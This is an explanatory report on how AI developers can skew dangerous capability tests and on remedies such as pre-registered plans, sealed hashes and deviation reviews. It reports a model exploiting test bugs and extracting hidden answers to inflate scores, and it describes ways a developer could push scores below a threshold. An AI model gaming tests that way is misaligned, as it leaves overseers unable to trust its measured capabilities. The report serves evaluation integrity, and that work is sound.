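# Limiting developer discretion in AI dangerous capability tests: registered plans, assessor-chosen checkpoints, proof of model identity and decision rules

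## What a developer can still choose when the test method is fixed

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy as abilities worth testing. The developer (the company that trains and releases the model) usually runs these tests. Sometimes an assessor (a person or body outside the company) runs its own tests or checks the developer's.

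According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use capability assessments to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, the level of capability at which they must add stronger safeguards or halt. Safeguards cost money and a halt costs more, so a developer has a financial interest in its own test scoring the model below the threshold.

Public bodies have begun to standardize how such tests work. NIST, the US standards institute, sought comments on a voluntary draft until March 2026. In its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed guidance. The network's members are nine countries and the European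 Union.

Suppose a developer has 40 checkpoints from one training run, each a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one point in training. Its cyber test has 100 tasks, and its threshold is 20% of tasks solved. Even if a standard fixes the 100 tasks and how to grade them, the developer must still decide which version to test, when to test it, what settings to use, how to turn the grades into a score, and what the score means.

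### The steps of an assessment

The first choice left to the developer is which version of the model to test, and it matters because earlier snapshots are often less capable than the final model. The International Network describes a test protocol as a set of decisions about which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers, but doesn't list the choice of version. The nearest thing to a rule is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what developers should disclose about their tests. Under this standard, developers should name the versions they tested, state whether any was identical to the one they released and, if none was, estimate the difference in capability. They should disclose their choice of version, but it is still theirs to make.

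When to test is a separate choice, although it narrows the first. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, drew an outline framework from the EU's Code of Practice in which each developer names the points, during development and after release, that trigger lighter and fuller tests. The developer then cannot test whenever it likes, but it still chooses the trigger points. If the full test falls at the end of the main training run, it will miss any ability the model gains in later fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to disclose how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, because in some past releases they had only a few days or even hours.

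The developer may also choose the settings, meaning the prompts, the tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on or off. These choices overlap with elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. Standard-setters leave this freedom on purpose, and for good reason. The International Network wants answers scored the same way for every model but lets prompts and settings vary with the goal, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Identical settings would make results comparable but would understate what some models can do.

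The EU's Code instead regulates the effort developers put into elicitation. Developers may follow the Code or show compliance with the law in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signatories must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matched to the abilities of likely misusers, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). An outsider can hardly check whether a developer has met that duty without knowing what else it could have tried.

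Choices at this step can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. If that is a relative gain, a model that solves 20 of the 100 tasks in the running example with the larger budget would solve 12 or 13 with the smaller one. OpenAI, itself a developer, calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and wants evaluators to label a score a lower bound if performance is still improving at their highest budget.

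A developer can also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for doing both, because the first test measures the protection and the second measures what an attacker gets by breaking it. Their review of company disclosures found that companies rarely did both. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining how often it refused. Removing safeguards does not always raise the score. On two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards did better.

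Standards fix scoring more tightly than any other step, through common rubrics and graders, but scoring still requires judgement. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours when first scored, and about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes the model got by exploiting the test.

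The answer format can matter as much. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared results from one virology test in two formats. OpenAI used multiple choice with a single right answer, and its new model o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. A reader of OpenAI's o3 report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than its predecessor. When the test's makers required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published their recommended format only after the o3 report had appeared.

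Finally, the developer can choose how to interpret the result, which the International Network places outside the scope of its guidance. In the running example, a developer whose model scores 17% can describe it as safely below the threshold or as too close to call, and the test method does not settle which. Under STREAM, developers should state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those ranges before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues prefer ranges set beforehand, to guard against developers changing the criteria after seeing the results.

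### What published reports leave out

Outsiders learn most of what they know about these choices from model reports (also called system cards), which developers publish with new models. STREAM provides a way to grade these reports on 28 criteria in six groups, which run from the threat that a test concerns to the interpretation of its results. It draws on consultations with 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies and nothing otherwise. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It also measures only disclosure, so a developer can earn full marks for a candid account of a bad test.

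Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these spring 2025 reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three graded independently before all three settled their differences, and the companies had a chance to object. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, and none met the other seven even in part. Those seven included a full description of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion, which correspond to the two steps where standards leave developers the most choice.

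Coverage also varied between tests in the same report. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one laboratory test and 8 of 22 on another. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the models are now several generations old. The authors' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found the opposite and notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms.

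Broader surveys find less disclosure. When the Future of Life Institute looked for elicitation details from eight developers in late 2025, it found some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. These are mostly general benchmarks, so the figures show reporting habits in the field and cannot be applied directly to dangerous capability tests.

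A missing detail does not prove manipulation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation methods because they would help attackers or are commercially valuable, and recommend giving the full details to an independent third party when this happens. But readers of the report cannot tell whether the developer left out a detail out of caution or to report selectively. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* also argues that companies usually do not explain why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety.

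### Displaced discretion and its size

When a rule fixes one step of an assessment, the developer can shift its discretion to a step that no rule covers (displaced discretion). For example, a developer that can no longer pick easy tasks can pick a favourable checkpoint, and one that must test a named checkpoint can put less effort into elicitation.

In the running example, a model with a true success rate of 20% on such tasks is exactly at the threshold. Its score on a test of 100 tasks will vary by luck, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A developer that tests one checkpoint and reports the score will report 20% on average. If it instead tests ten equally capable checkpoints and reports only the lowest score, the expected report falls to about 14%, because the lowest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard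 errors, or about 6 points, below the mean. The model then appears to be well below the threshold, although the test followed the standard and the reported score is genuine.

| Equally capable checkpoints tested | Expected lowest score, in standard errors below the true rate | Expected reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 15.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.8% |
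| 40 | 2.16 | 11.4% |

A single test of this model would give a result of 15% or less about one time in eight, but the lowest result from ten tests would be that low three times in four.

The calculation assumes a normal distribution, independent scores and equal ability. The normal approximation makes little difference here, since the exact binomial calculation gives 14.0% for ten checkpoints. Independence is more doubtful, because checkpoints from one training run will tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes their scores more similar. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap would shrink to 4.4 points and the reported score would be 15.6%. Real checkpoints also differ in ability, which would widen the gap because the developer could pick one that is both weaker and unlucky. A smaller token budget would lower the score further. The 14% figure is therefore an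 illustration, and the true effect could be smaller or larger.

A team can produce such a result without intending to. If it searches hard for errors whenever a score is alarmingly high but accepts low scores without rechecking them, it will skew its results toward low scores.

Developers have an incentive to score low on danger tests, because a low score spares them the safeguards that a high score would require. On the benchmarks they use for marketing they want high scores, and some companies have privately tested many variants to find the best performer. McCaslin and colleagues raise this kind of selective testing as a possible future concern for safety evaluations, not as something they had observed. Low scores are also easier to produce than high ones, since a tester only has to try less hard. Even honest errors tend to understate the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global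 AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Checks against inflated scores, such as searching the training data for leaked answers, do not detect scores that are too low.

### Which remedy limits which choice

Registration means lodging the assessment plan, with a date that others can verify, before anyone knows the results. This limits the developer's freedom to change the scoring, or to drop nine tests out of ten, after seeing the scores. If an assessor chooses the checkpoints and settings, the developer, which gains from a low score, no longer makes the decisions about version, timing and elicitation. The developer could still submit one model for testing and release another, and cryptographic proof that the two are the same is meant to prevent that. A decision rule limits discretion in interpreting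 the result by stating, before testing, what follows from each possible score. The developer in the example would then know in advance what it must do if the score is 17.

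## Writing and registering the assessment plan

In an assessment plan, testers state what they will test, how they will score it and how they will use the results. The plan limits their later choices only where its wording allows a single reading. To check this, the plan's author can ask two colleagues to use it to score the same invented test logs separately. If their scores differ, the plan still leaves a choice open.

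Vaccaro (2026) offers a template for registering experiments with AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Researchers can repeat these experiments so easily that they can redesign a study after seeing its outcome. Carro et al. (2026) propose PREP-Eval, a registration protocol for AI evaluations.

### What the plan must fix

The table applies ten items to the running example of 40 checkpoints, 100 cyber tasks and a 20% threshold. The hash in the third row is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

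| Item | Vague wording | Binding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The model poses no serious cyber risk." | "With safeguards off, the model solves fewer than 20% of tasks of this kind within three attempts." |
| Model version | "A recent checkpoint." | "The last of the 40 checkpoints, whatever the earlier ones scored." |
| Task set | "Our cyber test." | "All 100 tasks in version 2.1, with the file hash in annex A." |
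| Settings | "Standard settings." | "Safeguards off, highest reasoning effort, and the prompt and tools saved on the last day of elicitation." |
| Elicitation budget | "Reasonable effort." | "Two engineers improve the prompt and tools for ten working days, using 20 practice tasks outside the 100. Each attempt may use 100 million tokens." |
| Attempts per task | "Several attempts." | "Three attempts. One success is enough." |
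| Scoring | "The model completes the task." | "The model obtains the hidden file, even by breaking the test environment. A second score leaves such cases out." |
| Exclusions | "We will leave out invalid runs." | "Only a server failure in the log voids an attempt, and the tester repeats it. Refusals stay in the total of 100." |
| Stopping rule | "We will test until the score is stable." | "Testing ends after 300 valid attempts. Nobody adds up the score before then." |
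| Analysis | "We will compare the score with the threshold." | "Tasks solved divided by 100, with a 95% interval by Wilson's method." |

The rule for choosing the model version has to work even if that version does not exist yet. For example, "the last of the 40 checkpoints" identifies one file as soon as training ends, so the developer cannot swap it for a weaker one after seeing the scores. If fine-tuning follows, the plan needs another rule for the release version.

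Task sets change too. In January, METR (2026) updated the suite it uses for its time-horizon estimates, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. If a plan had named the suite but not the version, the tester could have chosen between two rather different tests.

Increasing the number of attempts can be enough to raise a model's score above the threshold. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any of the 100 tasks on a single attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 10%. With three independent attempts, it will solve about 27% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.9³). Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the rise would usually be smaller. For example, a model that always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the others will score 10% however many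 attempts it gets.

Exclusions can have a similar effect. A model that solves 17 of 100 tasks and refuses 15 scores 17% if the refusals stay in the total, but 20% if the tester leaves them out. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four registered studies of a language model and the software around it, keeps every question in the denominator whatever the model answers. This rule helps prevent testers from dropping awkward cases, but in a danger test it lowers the score of a model that refuses tasks. The plan should therefore set a number of refusals above which the result counts only as a lower bound on the model's capability.

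In the analysis, a percentage alone does not show how uncertain a result from 100 tasks is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. By the same method, a score of 17 out of 100 has an interval of about 11% to 26%, which includes the threshold. The decision rule specifies what the developer must do in that case.

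The plan should also record who will do the testing, who pays them and what access they will have. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described such context. The average was 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer or client selected and paid the evaluators. Testers can easily record these facts before they start, when nobody knows whether disclosing them will be embarrassing.

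### Why the scoring rule comes first

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at 50% reliability. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

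METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Anyone free to pick the rule after seeing the results could use the same logs to present the model as unremarkable or as an enormous leap.

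METR did not abuse that freedom, since it applied its usual rule and published the alternatives. But it regarded none of the three figures as robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A fixed scoring rule therefore removes a choice but does not make the measurement sound. The plan can prepare for this by setting a rate of cheating above which the testers must report the result as inconclusive.

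The plan should also name the people who decide what counts as cheating, and set the prompts in advance. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester who can still change them can still change the score. Excluding the cheating attempts as a compromise also affects the result. It left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

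METR's usual rule makes sense if the aim is to measure useful work. But in a cyber test, breaking the environment may be close to the skill being tested. Suppose the model in the running example solves 15 tasks as intended and another 10 by breaking the test environment. It scores 15% if those ten count as failures, 16.7% if the tester drops them and 25% if they count as successes. Only the last score crosses the threshold, so the binding wording in the first table counts the ten as successes and requires a second score without them.

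### Public, deposited and sealed plans

A plan in the developer's own files proves little, because the developer could rewrite it later and change the date. Registration therefore depends on a date that others can verify.

The simplest place to register a plan is a public registry, a website where a third party stores the text and stamps the date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its plan on one such site, the Open Science Framework. The paper lists its deviations from the plan in a separate section and reports that the plan was time-stamped before the paper was posted. That rules out a plan written after publication, but it does not by itself show that the plan came before the data. For a dangerous capability assessment, the plan must be dated before the first scored run, so the test logs need trustworthy dates as well.

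The author can instead deposit the plan with a regulator or an assessor, who reads it in confidence. A competent reader can object to loose wording before testing starts, a check that posting the plan on a website does not provide. However, the public has to rely on the recipient to confirm the plan's date and contents, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent an assessor from doing so.

Sealed registration lets the public verify the date without seeing the text. It works as follows:

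1. The developer saves the finished plan as one file. If the plan relies on other files, such as the 100 tasks, it includes their hashes.
2. The developer generates a long random string and adds it to the end of the file.
3. The developer runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters.
4. The developer publishes those 64 characters, together with its name, the subject of the assessment and a due date for the results. It does so somewhere that it does not control, such as a registry or a regulator's website.
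5. The testers carry out the assessment.
6. The developer publishes the plan and the random string. Anyone can now run them through the same function and compare the output with the characters from step 4.

The random string stops outsiders from guessing the plan and checking their guess against the hash. Assessment plans resemble one another, so an outsider who knew the usual form would only have to guess the details. With 40 possible checkpoints, 50 possible thresholds and 10 possible numbers of attempts, there are only 20,000 versions, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second. Adding a random string with 2²⁵⁶ possible values makes the search infeasible.

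A match in step 6 proves that this exact text existed when the hash appeared. The developer cannot have prepared a second plan with the same hash, because finding two files with the same hash would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best general method. The match does not prove that the plan was good, that the testers followed it or that the developer had not already run the test in private.

A seal also does not prove that there was only one plan. A developer could seal 40 plans, one for each checkpoint, and open only the one that turned out well. The register should therefore give each assessment a single numbered entry and require the developer to open every seal by its due date. Readers can then treat an unopened seal as an abandoned assessment. Someone else should hold a copy of the whole file, because a developer can also lose the random string or claim to have lost it.

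The tools for this are still at an early stage. One applicant on Manifund, a website for funding projects, is building a format for such commitments with a public registry. The applicant was still seeking money for a final specification, an independent security review and a way to verify a 2026 receipt in 2036. Developers do not need to wait for a dedicated product, because the cryptography is old and simple.

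### A physics study with locked criteria

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used hashes to lock the plan for a study in which three leading models had to work out the laws of an imaginary or outdated physics from everyday descriptions. The criteria for a correct answer were in ordinary language, so a researcher could otherwise easily have softened any criterion that gave an inconvenient result.

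Before generating any of the study's data, Zhang wrote a file for each of the three worlds with the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact prompts and the grading scripts. The file's header contains its SHA-256 hash, and a tag marks the version in git, the software that records the project's history. A file cannot in practice contain a hash of its entire contents, so the hash must leave out that line, and anyone who copies the method should state exactly which text the hash covers. An automatic check recomputes the hash whenever someone submits a change and rejects the change if the hash doesn't match the one in the header. To correct a mistake, Zhang has to issue a new version with its own hash and leave the old one in place.

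As a result, readers can see things that a finished paper might have left out. In one world, Zhang predicted that the models' most common error would be to invent a hidden substance such as energy, but this accounted for only one of the eight failures at the first stage. For the other two worlds, the main results come from a second locked round, in which Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for a compact, connected set of rules. In one of these worlds, the addition doubled the share of answers that passed a check on how well the model had organized its rules. Because both plans are public, readers can take this effect into account.

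The owner of a git project can rewrite its history, including the dates, and can switch off the automatic check, so Zhang overstates the protection in calling the registration irreversible. Zhang's account of the lock mentions no time stamp from an outside party. The method protects well against quiet edits and forgetfulness, but a developer with money at stake should also have to send the hash to someone else.

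Zhang calls registration "a floor and not a ceiling", because locked criteria do not guarantee good grading. Two AI models graded every answer, and the plan called for a human reviewer to settle their disagreements if these exceeded 25%, which happened in all three worlds. The OpenAI grader agreed with the human on 14 of the 17 main disputed cases in one world, but on only 2 of 12 in another. Relying on whichever grader had done better in an earlier round would have meant using the wrong one.

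### When "before results" is

Developers test their models throughout training, so the developer in the running example may have run the 100 tasks on 39 of its 40 checkpoints before anyone writes a plan. It is then too late to register a plan before any results exist. The plan's author can still register it before the named version is first scored on the final tasks, provided that they disclose what the developer already knew.

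Reuel and colleagues recommend two registrations in the checklist behind their Evaluation Cards, which they derived from 52 papers on evaluation practice. The makers of a test should register its design before they build it, and the testers should register a protocol before each use, with their hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations. The checklist also covers the expected score, pilot runs, held-back tasks, a plan for reporting the results, and a dated record of each deviation with the reason for it. But the team's online platform does not collect the protocol or the pilot runs. The team leaves these to separate registration systems because evaluators tend not to adopt reporting tools that require extra forms, so a reader of an Evaluation Card must look elsewhere to find out whether a plan existed.

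Pilot runs before registration reveal broken tasks, weak prompts and answers that the grading software cannot read, all of which would otherwise force deviations from the registered plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to keep a pilot separate from the real test. The researchers first ran their study on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, 11 configurations, the exclusion rules and the outcome measures, then waited for new models. Six eligible models appeared, and only the first, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test. The researchers labelled the other five exploratory, so they could not pick the most convenient of the six.

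A developer could do the same by using its previous model as the pilot and registering the plan before training the next one. No checkpoint of the new model would exist yet to influence the plan. But a plan written so early may fit the new model badly. *What Does a Harness Repair?* dealt with a smaller version of this problem by writing an exception into its plan. The plan named the graphics card and driver to be used and allowed one change before a set point in the study. The study used that one change, and any later change would have stopped the work.

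The same team recorded what it already knew when it froze the plan. A developer should likewise list every earlier run on the same or similar tasks, with the date, checkpoint, settings and score. If the list shows 14% for checkpoint 30 and 23% for checkpoint 35, and the plan names checkpoint 30, everyone can see that the developer chose the checkpoint that scored 9 percentage points lower. But an outsider cannot tell from the list whether it is complete.

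Fresh tasks avoid this reliance on the developer's honesty. If the final test uses tasks that the developer has never had, earlier scores cannot reveal its result. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, applied this principle strictly. After their last trial on the development tasks, the researchers wrote down each claim, the range they expected for the result, and the text they would print if the claim failed. They then scored the held-back tasks only once. Nine of the 13 outcomes came out as specified. The other four suggest how far findings can shift on new tasks, even when researchers try to be careful.

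ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keep such tasks. Writing new tasks is expensive, though. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the test's makers must first compare the two sets by running older models on both. A smaller set also gives a noisier score. For a model exactly at the threshold, cutting the test from 100 tasks to 50 raises the standard error from 4 to 5.7 percentage points.

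### Registering before access begins

Outsiders normally hear of an assessment only when someone publishes the result. If the developer withdraws access after an alarming interim score, or the assessor runs out of time, outsiders may never learn that the work started. If the assessor registers the plan before the developer grants access, a public entry remains even if the assessment is never finished or published.

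The ledger in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows what such a trace looks like. It lists the study's experiments with the date the researchers froze each protocol, the outcome and, in most cases, part of the protocol's hash. One experiment, frozen on 17 August 2026, is marked "not run", and others are marked "null" or "not supported". Readers of a normal paper would probably never have learned about the experiment that was not run. The researchers kept the ledger themselves, so its completeness depends on their good faith, which would not be the case with an independent registry.

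Readers can't tell from a missing result whether, for example, the developer blocked the work or the assessor lost its funding. Each entry should therefore have a due date and require a short closing statement of what happened. It should also name the developer and the assessor openly, even if the plan is sealed, because nobody will notice that an anonymous hash has no result. Early registration would also leave a record when a developer refuses access at the outset, which gives developers a reason to resist it. The assessor's agreement with the developer determines whether the assessor may publish the entry.

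### Hazardous content and unexpected findings

Some developers will object, with good reason, that a public plan would help attackers. ISED warns that test sets on weapons or cyberattacks may contain detailed instructions, and that a full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes them useless as tests.

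Very little of this material needs to be public for registration to work. The model version, number of attempts, scoring rule, exclusions and analysis are usually harmless, so the developer can publish them in full. It can seal the tasks and elicitation methods and give them to a regulator or another trusted body. ISED suggests publishing a description of how the makers built and validated the test set, perhaps with invented examples. If the whole plan must stay sealed, someone competent should read it before testing begins. Sealing hides the plan from critics as well as attackers, so without this review, any weaknesses will come to light only when it is too late to fix them.

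A fixed plan can leave room for discovery, although the other common objection is that it does not. Testers often learn what to look for only when they see a model at work, and it would be a mistake to ignore a new form of attack because nobody had predicted it. The plan can reserve time for open exploration, with the results reported in full under a separate label, and testers can register a new plan to follow up anything important.

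If an exploratory run produces a working attack that the testers can repeat, the model can carry out that attack, however they found it. A low score from an exploratory run is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have tried several settings and reported the lowest score. Exploratory runs can therefore reveal danger beyond what the registered test found, but a developer should not use them to replace a high registered score with a lower one.

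## Checking whether the plan was followed, and what registration has achieved

A registered plan limits a developer only if someone later compares it with the published report. Medical researchers have made such comparisons for years, and their work shows how to do it and how often plans and reports differ. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015.

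### Comparing the report with the plan

The reviewer first has to find the version of the plan that was in force before testing began. Goldacre and colleagues looked for a protocol dated before the trial started, then for a later protocol with a log of changes, and only then for an entry in a public registry. For one trial they found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, which left no single plan to check the report against.

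The reviewer then lists every measurement specified in the plan and searches the report for each one. Finally, the reviewer lists everything in the report that is not in the plan. In Goldacre's team, one researcher did this, a second checked it, and a senior colleague repeated it. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The team published its working sheets so that anyone could contest them, and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

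A report can describe a measurement in different words from the plan, but the conditions must be the same. In one trial, the researchers had planned a measurement at up to eight weeks and reported it at two and four weeks. Under CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, each time point is a separate outcome. In an AI assessment, a change in the number of attempts, token budget or safeguard settings should likewise make a score a separate outcome, so a score after one attempt cannot replace a planned score after three.

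Changing a plan is not misconduct. CONSORT allows changes to outcomes after a trial has started if the report declares and explains them. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct reporting and did not judge the reasons. The reviewer of a dangerous capability assessment should judge the reasons, because a change can lower the score whether or not the developer declares it.

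To make that possible, the testers should keep a deviation log as they work. Each entry should record what changed, when, who decided it, why, and which scores that person had already seen. A tester who halves the token budget after 60 tasks might be reacting to the scores, which would be impossible before the first scored run. Where possible, the report should also give the score with and without the change.

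The plan can set different rules for amendments before and after scoring begins. Until the first scored run, the developer can register a new version for any stated reason, but the old version stays on the register. After that, the developer should make only changes of a kind the plan allows, such as replacing a failed server, and someone who has not seen the scores should approve each one. If the testers discover an unforeseen fault, such as a grader that rejects correct answers, they should fix it and publish the scores from before and after the fix.

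Some discrepancies need a closer look. If a planned score is missing, the testers may have left it out because it was unwelcome. If the report includes a new score without labelling it as exploratory, the testers may have tried several and reported the one that looked best. Changed exclusions alter the denominator, which the final percentage often doesn't show. If the plan's time stamp is later than the first scored run in the logs, the testers could have written the plan to fit the result.

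Suppose the developer in the running example reports that its model solved 17% of the cyber tasks, below the 20% threshold. The reviewer compares the report with the plan and the log:

| Item | Registered plan | Published report | Deviation log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Last of the 40 checkpoints | Checkpoint 40 | No entry | Match |
| Token budget | 100 million per attempt | 50 million per attempt | Changed before scoring, to save money | Declared, but may lower the score |
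| Exclusions | Only a server failure voids an attempt, and the tester repeats it | Six tasks left out as "invalid" | No entry | Undeclared change |
| Main score | Tasks solved out of 100 | 16 out of 94, or 17% | No entry | Undeclared change |
| Score without break-ins | Required | Absent | No entry | Missing outcome |
| Score weighted by difficulty | Not planned | 12% | No entry | New outcome without a label |

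The reviewer asks for the logs of the six missing tasks and finds that the model solved all of them by breaking the test environment. The plan counts such cases as successes, so the score under the plan is 22 out of 100, which is above the threshold. It might have been higher with the full token budget. The developer's arithmetic was correct, and a reader without the plan would have had little reason to ask about the six tasks. The reviewer also needed the logs to see what had happened in those runs.

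### What reviewers found in medical journals

Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials and found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 (87%). The trial teams had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, the main measures of success, and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. They declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

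The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but one replied that it had never required authors to comply. Editors at another wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". One journal suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial.

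These figures measure how often reports departed from plans, but not how often the departures misled anyone. Goldacre and colleagues did not estimate how many conclusions would have changed. They cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the changes and found that they favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. Registration had made the discrepancies detectable, but neither the trials' authors nor most of the journals acted as if anyone would check.

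### Fewer positive results after registration

If registration restrains researchers, they should report fewer successes once it applies to them. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

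None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all the later ones had. Before registration, investigators could measure many things and present the one with the best result as the main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without a registered main outcome, investigators could have reported those 12 trials as successes.

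This comparison is observational. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so it cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials more often compared drugs with effective treatments, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

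In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug, even after the researchers controlled for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This comparison is also observational, and the researchers suggest that companies may have registered their most promising trials early. The two studies leave it uncertain how much registration alone changes results.

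The difference is larger in psychology, but the remedy studied there, the registered report, is stronger than registration alone. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data and promises to publish the paper whatever they find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

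Part of that gap may come from the kinds of study in each group. An earlier count in *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019) found that 42 of 68 registered reports repeated previous work, while none of the ordinary papers did. But even in registered reports of original work, only 54% of the hypotheses were supported. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. The format combines registration with early review and guaranteed publication, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. A developer that registers a plan in a public registry gets neither the review nor the guarantee.

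### Registration with and without a detailed plan

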